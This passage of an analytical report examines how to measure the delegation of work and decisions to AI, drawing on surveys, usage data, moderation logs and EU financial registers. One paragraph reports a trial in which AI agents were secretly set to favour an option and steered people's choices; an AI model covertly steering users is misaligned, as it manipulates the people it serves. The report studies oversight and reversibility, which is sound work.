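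A population can also cross the critical value after a long period of smooth change, for example if imitation becomes stronger. Bouchaud suggests that this happens when uncertainty grows, because people who no longer trust their own judgement rely more on what others do. Depositors might then start a bank run after bad news that would have caused only a few withdrawals in calmer times.

The share can also start to jump because people become more alike, which lowers σ. If J is 20 and σ is 10, the share rises smoothly as F increases. If σ falls to 7 while J stays at 20, the share jumps from about 30% to 86% when F reaches 40.3. Organisations that come to rely on the same AI supplier might move closer to such a jump both by raising J and by lowering σ.

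Applause is a real example of the effect of similarity. Castellano and colleagues describe recordings from theatres and opera houses in which people at first clapped quickly and out of step. They then slowed to about half that speed, at which their tempos differed less, and began to clap in unison. In the standard model, how strongly people must influence each other to fall into step is proportional to the spread of their tempos. By slowing down, an audience can therefore cross the critical point without anyone paying more attention to the others.

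The quantity to watch is n, the number of further people each switch prompts to switch. In the example with J = 30, n is 0.53 when 10% have switched, so one person's decision leads to about two switches in total, including their own. When 20% have switched, the total is about six, but F is then only 0.2 units from the jump. Monthly totals would show little of this, but records of who switched and when could show clusters of switches that grow as n approaches 1. Bouchaud regards such clusters, with a particular distribution of sizes, as the clearest test of the model, and says finding them would require data with finer time resolution than he and Michard had.

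## AI delegation in firms, sectors and tasks so far

Some researchers fear that people will hand their work and decisions to AI systems so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

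No single replacement of people by AI has to matter much. When AI can make a decision faster or more cheaply, a firm that leaves it to people falls behind its competitors, so each firm has a reason to delegate even if all of them would rather nobody did. Economic power also shapes politics and culture, so when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in the others too. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

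Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose that much influence without resisting. He thinks gradual scenarios include feedbacks that reinforce this loss but none that hinder it. People who lose jobs or autonomy often organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they bargained over AI in 2023. Laws and institutions also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so AI will spread at different speeds. He expects the process to branch, reverse or break off suddenly. This could happen before the technology reaches any technical threshold, because people react to what they expect of it.

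The critique is less convincing about how much resistance achieves. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He adds to the list of possible futures but offers no way to tell which is likely.

Each paper also relies on a mechanism that could work against the shape it predicts. Competitive pressure is a form of coupling, because each firm that delegates gives its rivals another reason to delegate, and strong enough coupling makes the total jump suddenly. Differences between countries spread out the thresholds and make the world total smoother, so in Jedlička's account conflict, rather than uneven diffusion, could break the trend. Neither paper estimates how strong these influences are. The available data are of limited help because most of them measure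 the use of AI rather than the delegation of work or decisions.

### A survey question that changed

The broadest regular measure comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The survey, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels that take turns. About one business in ten responds, which gives roughly 20,000 answers per round. The sampling error is therefore about 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting, so the 4-point rise is not chance. The level of AI use is less certain, because businesses that use AI may be more or less willing to respond than others.

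Earlier figures are not comparable with those collected since November 2025, because the survey question changed. Until then it concerned AI "in producing goods or services". It now covers any business function, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that employment-weighted use had slipped to 11% in autumn 2025. On the new question, the employment-weighted figure for the following months was 32%. A change-point test on the joined series would find a large shift in November 2025, for much the same reason that a new satellite sensor can make a forest appear to change suddenly.

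As a group, firms predicted their AI adoption well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match on the old question. Around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June. These matches don't show that the firms that planned to adopt were the ones that did, since some may have dropped their plans while others adopted without planning to.

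Surveys give very different national figures for almost the same months. TechInformed compares several of these figures, including the 41% and 78% estimates below.

| US figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Firms that used AI to produce goods or services, weighted by employees | Autumn 2025 |
| 18% | Firms that used AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 |
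| 32% | The same firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| 41% | Workers who used generative AI for work | November 2025 |
| 78% | Workers employed by a firm that has adopted AI | Around the end of 2025 |

Weighting by employees raises the figure from 18% to 32% because large firms adopt more often, just as counting telephones instead of cities gave a different picture of the dial. The gap between 32% and 78% is harder to explain, since both are shares of workers at adopting firms. The surveys use different questions and respondents, and some respondents may count trivial uses. If the last two rows are both right, at least 37% of workers don't use generative AI for work even though their firm has adopted AI.

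None of these percentages measures how much work a firm delegates to AI, so a shop whose owner drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle its claims.

### Sectors that hardly moved

In the two weeks to 3 May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the Information sector and 33.9% in Finance and Insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in Retail Trade and 19.8% nationally. Neither of the two leading sectors had seen a statistically significant change since December. Their rates may still have changed, because the survey is too small to detect a modest shift in one sector over a few months, although it can detect one nationally. If 400 Information firms answered in each round, for instance, the sector's rate would have to change by about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant.

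Firm size matters about as much as sector. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* follows the same survey to 9 August 2026 and finds rates from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the rate reaches 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

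Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census Bureau asked about 15 functions, such as marketing, finance and human resources, and 57% of AI users had integrated AI into three or fewer. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52%.

### More use by the same users

The share of people who use AI can level off while the amount they use keeps growing. Mint's article collected several signs of a plateau in 2025. In one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In another, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Yet the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that the share who used it for work at all rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

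Records from an AI developer show much faster growth. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted the output tokens produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy for their staff. Output tokens are the pieces of words in which a model writes its answers. The total grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among the organisations that had already adopted by June 2025. If the starting level is 1, existing customers added 3 of the 6 units of growth. A survey asking only whether organisations used AI would have missed that half, because these customers were users throughout.

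Token counts are a poor measure of delegation, though, because they rise when a model writes longer answers, even if no one hands over more work. The data also leave out all rival products and use through personal accounts, and the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as paid contractors.

The same records show who uses the product most, but not what share of each profession has adopted it, because the number of employees in each role is unknown. Among active users, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their own firm, while executives sent fewer than average. In a typical week, more than half of the users asked for help with documentation or technical writing. Executives were relatively more likely to ask for overviews of a topic or about legal matters. Message counts would rank a trainee who sends fifty questions above an executive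 who sends one before a large decision, even though the executive may be handing over more influence.

### Code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

The largest changes on record come from companies that build AI. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has reported that AI generated 25% of its new code, then 50%, then 75%. Both companies calculated these figures themselves and have an interest in high ones because they sell the models.

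Even an accurate figure for AI's share of output can overstate how much work it has taken over from people. Suppose a company's engineers write 100,000 lines of code a month and AI writes 2,000, about 2% of the total. If AI's output rises to 400,000 lines while the engineers still write 100,000, its share rises to 80%, although it has replaced none of their code. AI has probably replaced some human work at both companies, but the percentage doesn't show how much, or who decides what to build, who checks the result and who can reject it.

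Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, come closer to measuring delegation. They study Codex, an OpenAI tool that can inspect files, run commands and change documents on a user's behalf. People mostly ask it to carry out work, such as fixing a program or analysing data, and less often for advice. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. (An automated classifier estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced person.)

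By June 2026, Codex was producing 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's own staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT together. The share was 63.3% in other organisations and 16.5% on personal accounts. OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and can use them without limit, so their share is an extreme case. It may show where other companies are heading, but it could also reflect conditions that few of them will ever have. Codex used an external tool in 60.3% of its exchanges and ChatGPT in 21.9%, so some work on ChatGPT is also delegated, and some use of Codex is ordinary conversation.

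### Who makes the decision

Figures on decisions are much scarcer than those on work. Content moderation is an exception, because European Union law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict content and to disclose whether they used automated means. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds from these statements that TikTok's moderation is predominantly fully automated, while X's is almost entirely manual.

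The statements count decisions, as a measure of delegation should, but platforms label those decisions inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their general transparency reports, yet classified none of their individual decisions as fully automated. If a person approves a machine's suggestion within a second, a platform could label the decision either automated or human. Some of the software may also be simple filters that platforms used long before the current generation of AI.

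Few small-business workers who use AI let it work largely on its own. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos. Of the workers who use AI, 64% mainly use it for their own productivity, for example to draft or summarise, and 6% use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The adoption rate is therefore many times higher than the rate of this kind of delegation.

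People can also hand over personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. In some, users asked what to say to a partner, appeared to send the answer word for word and came straight back for the next message. The researchers rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or hand over actions that depend on personal values. Severe cases of the first risk, the most common, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and severe cases of the other two were rarer.

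Two of this study's four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument the study helps to test, and the other two work at Anthropic. The study measures the potential for harm within a single conversation, so it can't show whether a person delegates more from one month to the next.

### Whether local changes are abrupt

Two tests helped to distinguish sudden from gradual change in the Baltic bays: whether most bays were near one extreme or the other, and whether a long series from a single bay contained a break. The Census Bureau's main question can't be used for the first test because a yes-or-no answer puts every firm at one extreme or the other, even if each firm took years to adopt AI.

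The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is more informative. Since 18% of firms use AI and 57% of those use it in one to three functions, about 82% of all firms use it in none, 10% in one to three and 8% in four or more. If firms usually switched over completely, the distribution should have a second peak near 15 functions. The groups are too broad to rule out a small peak there, but it could contain at most 8% of firms.

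A Goldman Sachs survey of US small businesses also supports this. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the businesses used AI in August 2026 and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. So 71% were between no use and full integration, whereas only 10% of the observations in the Baltic bays were between the extremes. The 2,473 respondents had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they don't represent small businesses in general, and the owners judged for themselves whether AI was "fully integrated".

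Both surveys suggest that firms don't usually shift to AI all at once, but single tasks within them still could. A firm with 50 kinds of work could look half-converted for years even if each kind took only a week to switch, much as large cities did while their telephone exchanges converted one by one.

In the Codex data, use is concentrated among a minority of individual users. Only 17.3% of the people active on organisational accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 63.3% of the tokens. On average, a Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with ChatGPT. If everyone had moved at the same pace, each person would have produced about 63% of their output with Codex, but more than 80% had not used it in that period. The total therefore doesn't describe a typical user. It also doesn't show how fast anyone switched, because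 a heavy user may have reached that level in a day or over several months.

Data series from single organisations have too few points for the second test. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose by about 5 percentage points a month on average between February 2025 and May 2026. That is ten times as fast as the national adoption rate rose, although the two figures measure different things. We can't tell from two published values whether the rise was steady. Google's three values look more like a climb than a jump, but there could have been jumps between them. Each company's total also combines many teams, which may have changed at different times.

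Two longer records contain possible breaks, and in both the change affected many users at once. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers note that the kind of people who give feedback may also have changed. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, use began growing faster in early 2026 among all customers, whether they had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise recently or two years earlier.

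The acceleration came at the same time across organisations, which suggests that something changed for all of them, such as a better model or a new feature. If each had been learning at its own pace, the acceleration would have come at different times. A sudden shared change can make tasks with quite different thresholds shift in the same month.

None of these studies follows one kind of decision in one organisation, such as refunds at a retailer or loan approvals at a bank, as it passed from people to software, so their figures can't show whether that change was sudden or gradual. The platforms' statements come closest, but their labels are inconsistent, so a change in reporting could look like a change in who decides.

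### Small effects on jobs and output

Many more firms use AI than report effects from it. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89% reported none on productivity. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it.

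American data show a similar pattern. According to the 2026 Census study, 66% of firms that used AI used it only to support people in their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, and 2% of firms made AI-related job cuts. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. The last two figures almost cancel out, so total employment would barely change even though AI had affected staffing at about one in nine of these businesses.

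*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that job cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more business functions and invested in changing their operations. After accounting for these factors, it finds no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks for which workers use AI. AI use may lead to job cuts, but firms that want to cut jobs may also invest in AI for that purpose. In either case, a rising adoption rate alone is a weak predictor of job losses.

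The steps that people still carry out may explain part of the gap between use and output. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on single tasks led to much smaller gains in finished products, because later human work slowed completion. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a program and AI makes it three times as fast, the release takes only 20% less time. A company could delegate most of its coding and see little change in output until it also delegated testing and approval. Output might then rise suddenly, even though AI had been writing most of the code for years.

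Firms have been better at predicting their use of AI than its effect on jobs. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, describes an earlier Census survey in which about 27% of firms using AI had replaced worker tasks and about 5% reported a change in employment. The firms expected that 5% share to rise to nearly 12% in the near future. The 2% in the later study counts only job cuts, so the two surveys are not directly comparable, but they show no sign of such a rise. Executives in the four-country survey now expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the three years to 2028, while American employees who answered the same question expect it to increase employment by 0.5%.

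## How finely AI delegation would have to be tracked

No established standard seems to exist for how detailed a record of AI delegation needs to be. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on work with AI, found no validated measure of how firms divide decisions between people and AI systems. One therefore has to infer the right level of detail, mainly from the bays, telephone exchanges and factories where someone kept local records.

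### One kind of decision in one organisation

Local shifts in the Baltic and in the telephone network showed up in records of single bays and single exchanges, which were the units that shifted. With AI, the unit that shifts as a whole is plausibly one kind of decision in one organisation, such as loan approval at a bank, benefit eligibility at a welfare agency or code review at a software company. Each kind of decision usually has its own staff, software and rules, so an organisation can hand over one to AI and keep the others. It is not yet known whether organisations do this abruptly.

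A whole firm is often too coarse a unit. Suppose a bank already uses AI to write advertisements and then lets it approve consumer loans. The bank would answer yes to the Census Bureau's main question both before and after the change. The number of business functions in which it reports using AI might not change either, since the survey's 15 functions are as broad as finance and customer service. Even the share of decisions made by AI across the whole sector would hardly move. If the bank makes 2% of the sector's decisions, and 2% of those are about consumer loans, that share rises by 0.04 percentage points. A survey of businesses also leaves out welfare agencies, though a single agency may decide the claims of a whole region.

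Company-wide figures on code are too coarse as well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges. If Anthropic also let Claude approve all of that code, the figure would stay the same.

Pistillo and his co-authors at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warn that company-wide shares can conceal whole lines of research that AI leads from start to finish. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. Suppose this work consisted of ten lines of research with ten equal tasks each. Claude might then lead two or three tasks in every line, or all the tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The total is 26% either way, but in the second case two lines could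 advance with people only supervising. Pistillo and his colleagues give no example of a line that has reached this point, so their warning is about what could happen without showing in the total. They want companies to report the level of automation for each category of task and to flag any line in which AI leads every task.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a practical rule for how finely to divide work, which is to split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. O*NET is an American database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, found those tasks far too broad for tracking AI research. Using the rule, its team listed more than 60 tasks for AI research alone and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Applied to a bank, the rule would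 separate small consumer loans from mortgages if one were likely to switch years before the other. The rule therefore divides work only where the thresholds differ. Since nobody knows the thresholds in advance, a first list would need revising as the data came in.

Finer divisions aren't always better. In *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, Nijp, Temme and colleagues (2019) explain that coarse satellite images mix several kinds of vegetation in one pixel, while very fine ones pick up shadows and differences in lighting. Similarly, weekly figures for a single loan officer would mostly reflect which applications happened to arrive.

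The choice of categories matters as much as the resolution. In a satellite image of woodland in Sudan, about a third of the area was neither forest nor bare soil and was probably covered by herbaceous plants. The vegetated share was 80% when Nijp and colleagues counted this third as vegetation and 47% when they counted it as bare soil. Decisions have a similar middle category, in which software recommends and a person approves. Changing whether these decisions count as delegated could alter the total more than a real shift in delegation would, so a useful record has to list them separately.

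### Suppliers, rivals and rules that link the units

Even well-chosen units can shift together if they depend on the same supplier. Suppose each of 200 units has a 1% chance of shifting in any month. If they are independent, about two shift in a typical month, and ten or more almost never do. Now suppose four suppliers serve 50 units each, and each supplier has a 1% chance per month of causing all its units to shift at once. No units shift in 96% of months, but in nearly all the others 50 shift together. The average is still two a month. Real customers wouldn't all shift at once, since some test a new model for months and others keep the old version, but a shared supplier can make many small units behave more like one large one.

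Two banks might buy loan software from different companies that both rely on the same AI model. A record of delegation should therefore include both the supplier and the supplier's supplier.

Since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union have had to keep this kind of record for information and communication technology (ICT), in a register of their contracts with outside providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) specifies the register's tables. Each combination of firm, licensed activity and function gets its own identifier, so a firm with two licensed activities has two entries for sales. This level of detail is close to one kind of decision in one organisation. The register also ranks suppliers by their position in the chain, with 1 for the direct provider, 2 for that provider's subcontractor and so on. For critical or important functions, firms must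 list every subcontractor whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service.

According to the European Banking Authority's *Preparations for reporting of DORA registers of information*, supervisors also use the registers to decide which providers are critical to the sector. Risk Ledger, which sells tools for managing supplier risk, reports that supervisors designated 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. This points to concentration in financial technology generally, but it doesn't show how many firms rely on the same AI model. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, notes in *DORA* that supervisors also use the entries together with reports of major incidents. With both, someone could check how many functions at how many firms failed when one supplier had an outage.

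Research on shared AI models deals mostly with what the models decide. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still lead them all to make errors on the same cases. Bommasani and others found in 2022 that systems built from shared components tend to reject the same people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that AI agents built on one model can fail at the same time on the same inputs, even without influencing each other.

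The size of the problem is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Raghavan has since taken a milder view of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm across a whole domain fail and that the better objections are not decisive.

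Their conclusion is about whether a shared algorithm treats people badly, not whether its users hand over decisions at the same time. There is little direct evidence on timing, and the main example is the simultaneous acceleration in ChatGPT Enterprise use in early 2026. Even if a shared model makes everyone act alike at first, markets can lead them to act differently later. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents in a simulated freight market agreed extremely closely on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to their actions.

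Competition and regulation can also synchronise shifts, but probably with different timing. If a new model is the cause, the supplier's customers should change soon after its release, whatever their industry. If competition is the cause, a firm should follow its direct rivals after a delay, whichever supplier it uses. If a new rule is the cause, changes should occur around the date it takes effect, where it applies. To tell these causes apart, a record must include the date, supplier, market and jurisdiction of each shift. Without such dates, it is also much harder to estimate critical coupling, the point at which imitation causes a total to jump.

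### The cost of asking about 200 cells

Nobody could survey every decision in every organisation, so a statistical office would have to group them. With 20 sectors and 10 kinds of decision there are 200 combinations, or cells. For a share p and a margin of error m at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of answers needed in each cell is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

The number of answers needed is largest when p is one half. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 answers per cell, or 77,000 a round for 200 cells. The Census Bureau's survey gets about 20,000 answers a round. Spread evenly over the 200 cells, that would be 100 per cell, with a margin of about 10 points.

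The number of firms could be much smaller than 77,000, because one firm can answer for several kinds of decision. If every firm made all ten kinds, 7,700 firms would be enough. But many firms don't make all ten (few restaurants approve loans, for example), and some cells would contain too few firms to reach 385, so the number needed lies somewhere between these figures. Each firm would also have a longer questionnaire, which could lower a response rate that is already about one in ten.

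A total based on all 77,000 answers would still be a poor way to detect a local shift. If one cell goes from 5% to 80% and the others stay the same, the total rises by only 0.375 points, because the 75-point increase is averaged over 200 equally weighted cells. When shares are near one half, the margin of error is about 0.35 points for the total and about 0.5 points for the change between two separate rounds. When most shares are close to 5%, the margins are less than half as large, so the rise would be statistically detectable. But it would look like ordinary growth, since the national adoption rate has been rising by about half a point a month, and the total couldn't show which cell had changed.

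Inside the cell, by contrast, even 20 answers a round would usually reveal a rise of 75 points. Most of the 385 answers are needed only for a precise estimate of each level, which matters less if the aim is to find abrupt shifts. For that aim, a survey with many cells and few answers in each would be better than one with a few large, precisely measured cells.

But a cell is still a group of units, so its share can rise smoothly even if each bank in it switches suddenly. To find out how abruptly single units change, the survey has to cover the same firms each time and measure what share of each kind of decision AI makes, not only whether they use it.

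### Ten false alarms a round

Testing many cells for change produces false alarms. If a statistician tests each of the 200 cells at the 5% level, about 10 will appear to have changed in every round even if none has. A quarterly survey would produce about 40 false alarms a year, and a few real shifts could easily be missed among them.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell then has to pass at the 0.025% level, and only about one round in 20 contains a false alarm, but a change has to be larger to count.

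| Answers per cell | Answers per round | Change that counts in a single test (points) | Change that counts after correcting for 200 tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 31 | 58 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 20 | 37 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 14 | 26 |
| 385 | 77,000 | 7 | 13 |

These figures assume shares near one half and a fresh sample in each round. A survey would miss a true change of exactly the size given about half the time. The Census Bureau's survey could provide about 100 answers per cell if each business answered for one cell. With that many answers, a shift from 5% to 80% would stand out clearly after the correction, but a rise of 10 points would not. Less strict corrections, which limit the share of false alarms among the flagged cells, would find more of the moderate shifts but would also flag a few cells by mistake.

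Correcting for chance does not remove an error that all cells share, such as the one caused by the change of wording in the Census survey. According to the Federal Reserve, one survey of firms in November 2025 found that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI of any kind and 54% were at firms that used generative AI. The definition alone made a difference of 24 points, nearly five times the margin of error that the 385 answers would give.

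A statistical office could save money by asking its more detailed questions less often. It might ask about firms in every round, business functions once a quarter and individual kinds of decision once a year. These levels are similar to those in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which separates firms, functions and workers' tasks. The detailed questions would need a fixed schedule, because if statisticians asked them only after the total had changed, they would miss shifts that don't show up in the total. They couldn't rely on early-warning signals in the total either, because averaging dilutes them.

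Another option is to follow a few sentinel units closely, as researchers did with the fish at Forsmark. Twenty organisations that reported weekly could show whether a handover takes days or years, and what comes before it. But they would give little warning of shifts elsewhere. If 20 out of 200 cells had a sentinel, there would be only a 10% chance that the next cell to shift had one, unless someone could guess which cells were closest to their thresholds.

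Administrative logs don't require sampling. The European Commission publishes the statements in which online platforms explain their moderation decisions. In August 2026, its database showed 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 20 million a day. It listed 42% of the decisions as fully automated. With that many records, researchers might be able to date a change on a single platform to within a day.

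The 42% figure describes few platforms well, since TikTok's moderation is predominantly automated and X's is almost entirely manual. The figure can also rise without any platform handing more decisions over to automation. Suppose one platform makes 40 million decisions, all automated, and another makes 60 million, all by people. If the first platform doubles its volume, the automated share rises from 40% to 57%. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that automated systems enforced the vast majority of the decisions. The gap between that finding and 42% could come from the choice of platforms, the period or the definition of automation. A log of single decisions therefore needs to keep the platforms separate and use the same definitions for all of them.

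### What to publish besides the mean

The most important addition is the distribution across units. Suppose AI makes 5% of the decisions in each of 200 cells, and another four cells jump to 80% each quarter for a year. The mean rises by 1.5 points a quarter to 11%, just as it would if every cell rose by 1.5 points a quarter. But in the first case the year ends with 16 cells at 80% and 184 at 5%, while in the second all 200 are at 11%.

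Counting the units that cross a stated level each quarter would show the difference as it happened. At a level of 50%, the count is four a quarter in the first economy and zero in the second. Crossings in each direction need separate counts, because otherwise two units that return to human decisions would cancel two that leave. If the records are frequent enough, publishing crossings of 20% and 80% as well would show roughly how long units take to change. Annual data can't distinguish a handover that took a weekend from one that took ten months.

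Labels alone can't show who decides. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A loan officer who sees only the software's summary of an application may have formal authority without real authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

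*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring how many actions AI tools initiate in a given workflow and how often people override them. Override rates are hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking. An organisation can find out which by planting errors. If it adds 100 flawed recommendations to the queue and reviewers reject 30, they miss about 70% of such flaws. American airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images for the same purpose. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for AI companies and note that reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results are probably too favourable.

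A third thing to publish is whether people could still take the task back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Suppose a lender had 50 officers who each decided 20 applications a day, and kept only five of them after software took over. If the software failed, those five could handle 100 of the 1,000 daily applications, or 10%. That percentage would be a simple measure of reversibility, and the lender could check it by having its officers work without the software for a day. A low percentage suggests hysteresis, because the software would have to become much worse than the lender would originally have accepted before the lender rebuilt its old department.

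The EU's financial register has fields that come close to this. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record whether they have an exit plan and whether taking the service back would be easy, difficult or highly complex. They also rate how easily they could replace the supplier and how much damage stopping the service would do. But a bank that moved an AI model from its supplier's computers to its own would have taken the service back without returning any decisions to people. A register of AI delegation would need separate fields on returning decisions to people.

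Authorities can collect and publish counts of reversed decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. But a platform could correct every mistaken decision on appeal and still be unable to moderate without its software, so these counts do not measure how much it depends on that software.

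### How existing instruments compare

No existing instrument combines a fine unit, regular measurement, information on suppliers and a test of reversibility, but each has some of these.

| Instrument | Smallest unit recorded | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business surveys | Firm, or a business function within it | Cover most of the private economy | Rarely ask who makes a decision |
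| EU log of moderation decisions | One decision on one platform | Can date a local shift closely | Inconsistent labels, and only one kind of decision |
| EU financial register | One function within one firm | Shows shared suppliers and difficulty of exit | Covers technology services, not AI delegation |
| Developers' usage reports | One conversation or task | Show fast changes across many customers | Leave out rival products and work that people still do |
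| Public registers of algorithms | One system in one public body | Cover decisions about citizens | Usually describe a system rather than measure its use |
| Incident databases | One reported failure | Can point to a shared cause | No count of the decisions that caused no trouble |

Developers can see how customers use a model as soon as it is released, sooner than any survey could. Anthropic now reports how complex tasks are, what skill they require, what they are for, how independently the AI worked and whether it succeeded. It has also promised more detailed and frequent data and wants to serve as an ["early warning signal"] for disruption. But a customer who switches to Claude from a rival product looks the same in these data as one who has just given Claude work that people used to do. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would need a figure for all of the customer's work, which only the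 customer has.

Public registers of algorithms, such as those in Britain and the Netherlands, list systems that government bodies use. An entry for a benefits system could identify a unit worth following, but it would show a shift only if it included the number of claims the system decides each month. Incident databases are better suited to studying coupling. Ten failures on one day at ten customers of the same supplier would strongly suggest coupling, although the number of recorded incidents can also rise because journalists pay more attention.

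Combining existing instruments is probably more realistic than building a new one. The identifiers in the financial register could be extended to AI services, and a survey could cover the sectors that have no log, but the instruments would have to use matching categories. The financial register lets each firm name its functions as it likes, which makes it hard to compare loan approval at two banks. In content moderation, the European Commission has aligned the categories in the log of single decisions with those in the platforms' periodic reports, so researchers can check one against the other. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says those reports break the figures down by type of content, country and month, and record whether platforms upheld or reversed their decisions on appeal.

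### Objections to detailed tracking

Detailed figures can expose trade secrets. If a cell contains only two firms, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. Statistical offices already suppress such cells, so the published data would omit some of the most concentrated markets. A count of crossings over many cells would reveal less, and firms could send the detailed figures to a regulator in confidence, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend for AI companies. But the same researchers note that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, so outsiders had to take the conclusion largely on trust.

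The burden on firms is a better reason to limit the number of questions than to avoid detail altogether. A small shop shouldn't have to classify ten kinds of decision every quarter. For the financial register, firms have to report the full chain of subcontractors only where a service supports a critical or important function. A register of AI delegation could similarly require full detail only for decisions with serious consequences. Where software already logs each decision, reporting from those logs would also be cheaper than filling in a questionnaire.

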